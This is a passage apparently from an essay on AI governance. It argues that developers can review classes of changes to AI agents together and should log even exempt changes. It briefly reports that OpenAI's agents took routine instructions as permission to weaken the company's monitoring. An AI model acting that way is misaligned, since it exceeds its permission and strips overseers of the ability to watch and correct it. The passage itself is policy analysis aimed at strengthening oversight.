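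This objection holds for changes reviewed separately. But one argument can cover a whole class of changes, such as all those that affect only a program's appearance, and Anthropic's policy already allows its Risk Reports to analyse similar models together. Lundgren and Stefánsson might call this the *de minimis* principle again, since it lets engineers stop thinking about some risks. But the developer has examined the whole class, including how many changes it contains, and has sorted the changes by what they let the agent do rather than by a guess at a tiny probability.

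Developers will misclassify some changes. OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, and an engineer would probably have classed those instructions as harmless. So developers should log even exempt changes, which takes a few seconds and can be automated. Without a log, the next reviewer can't know *n*, the number of steps the developer has taken.
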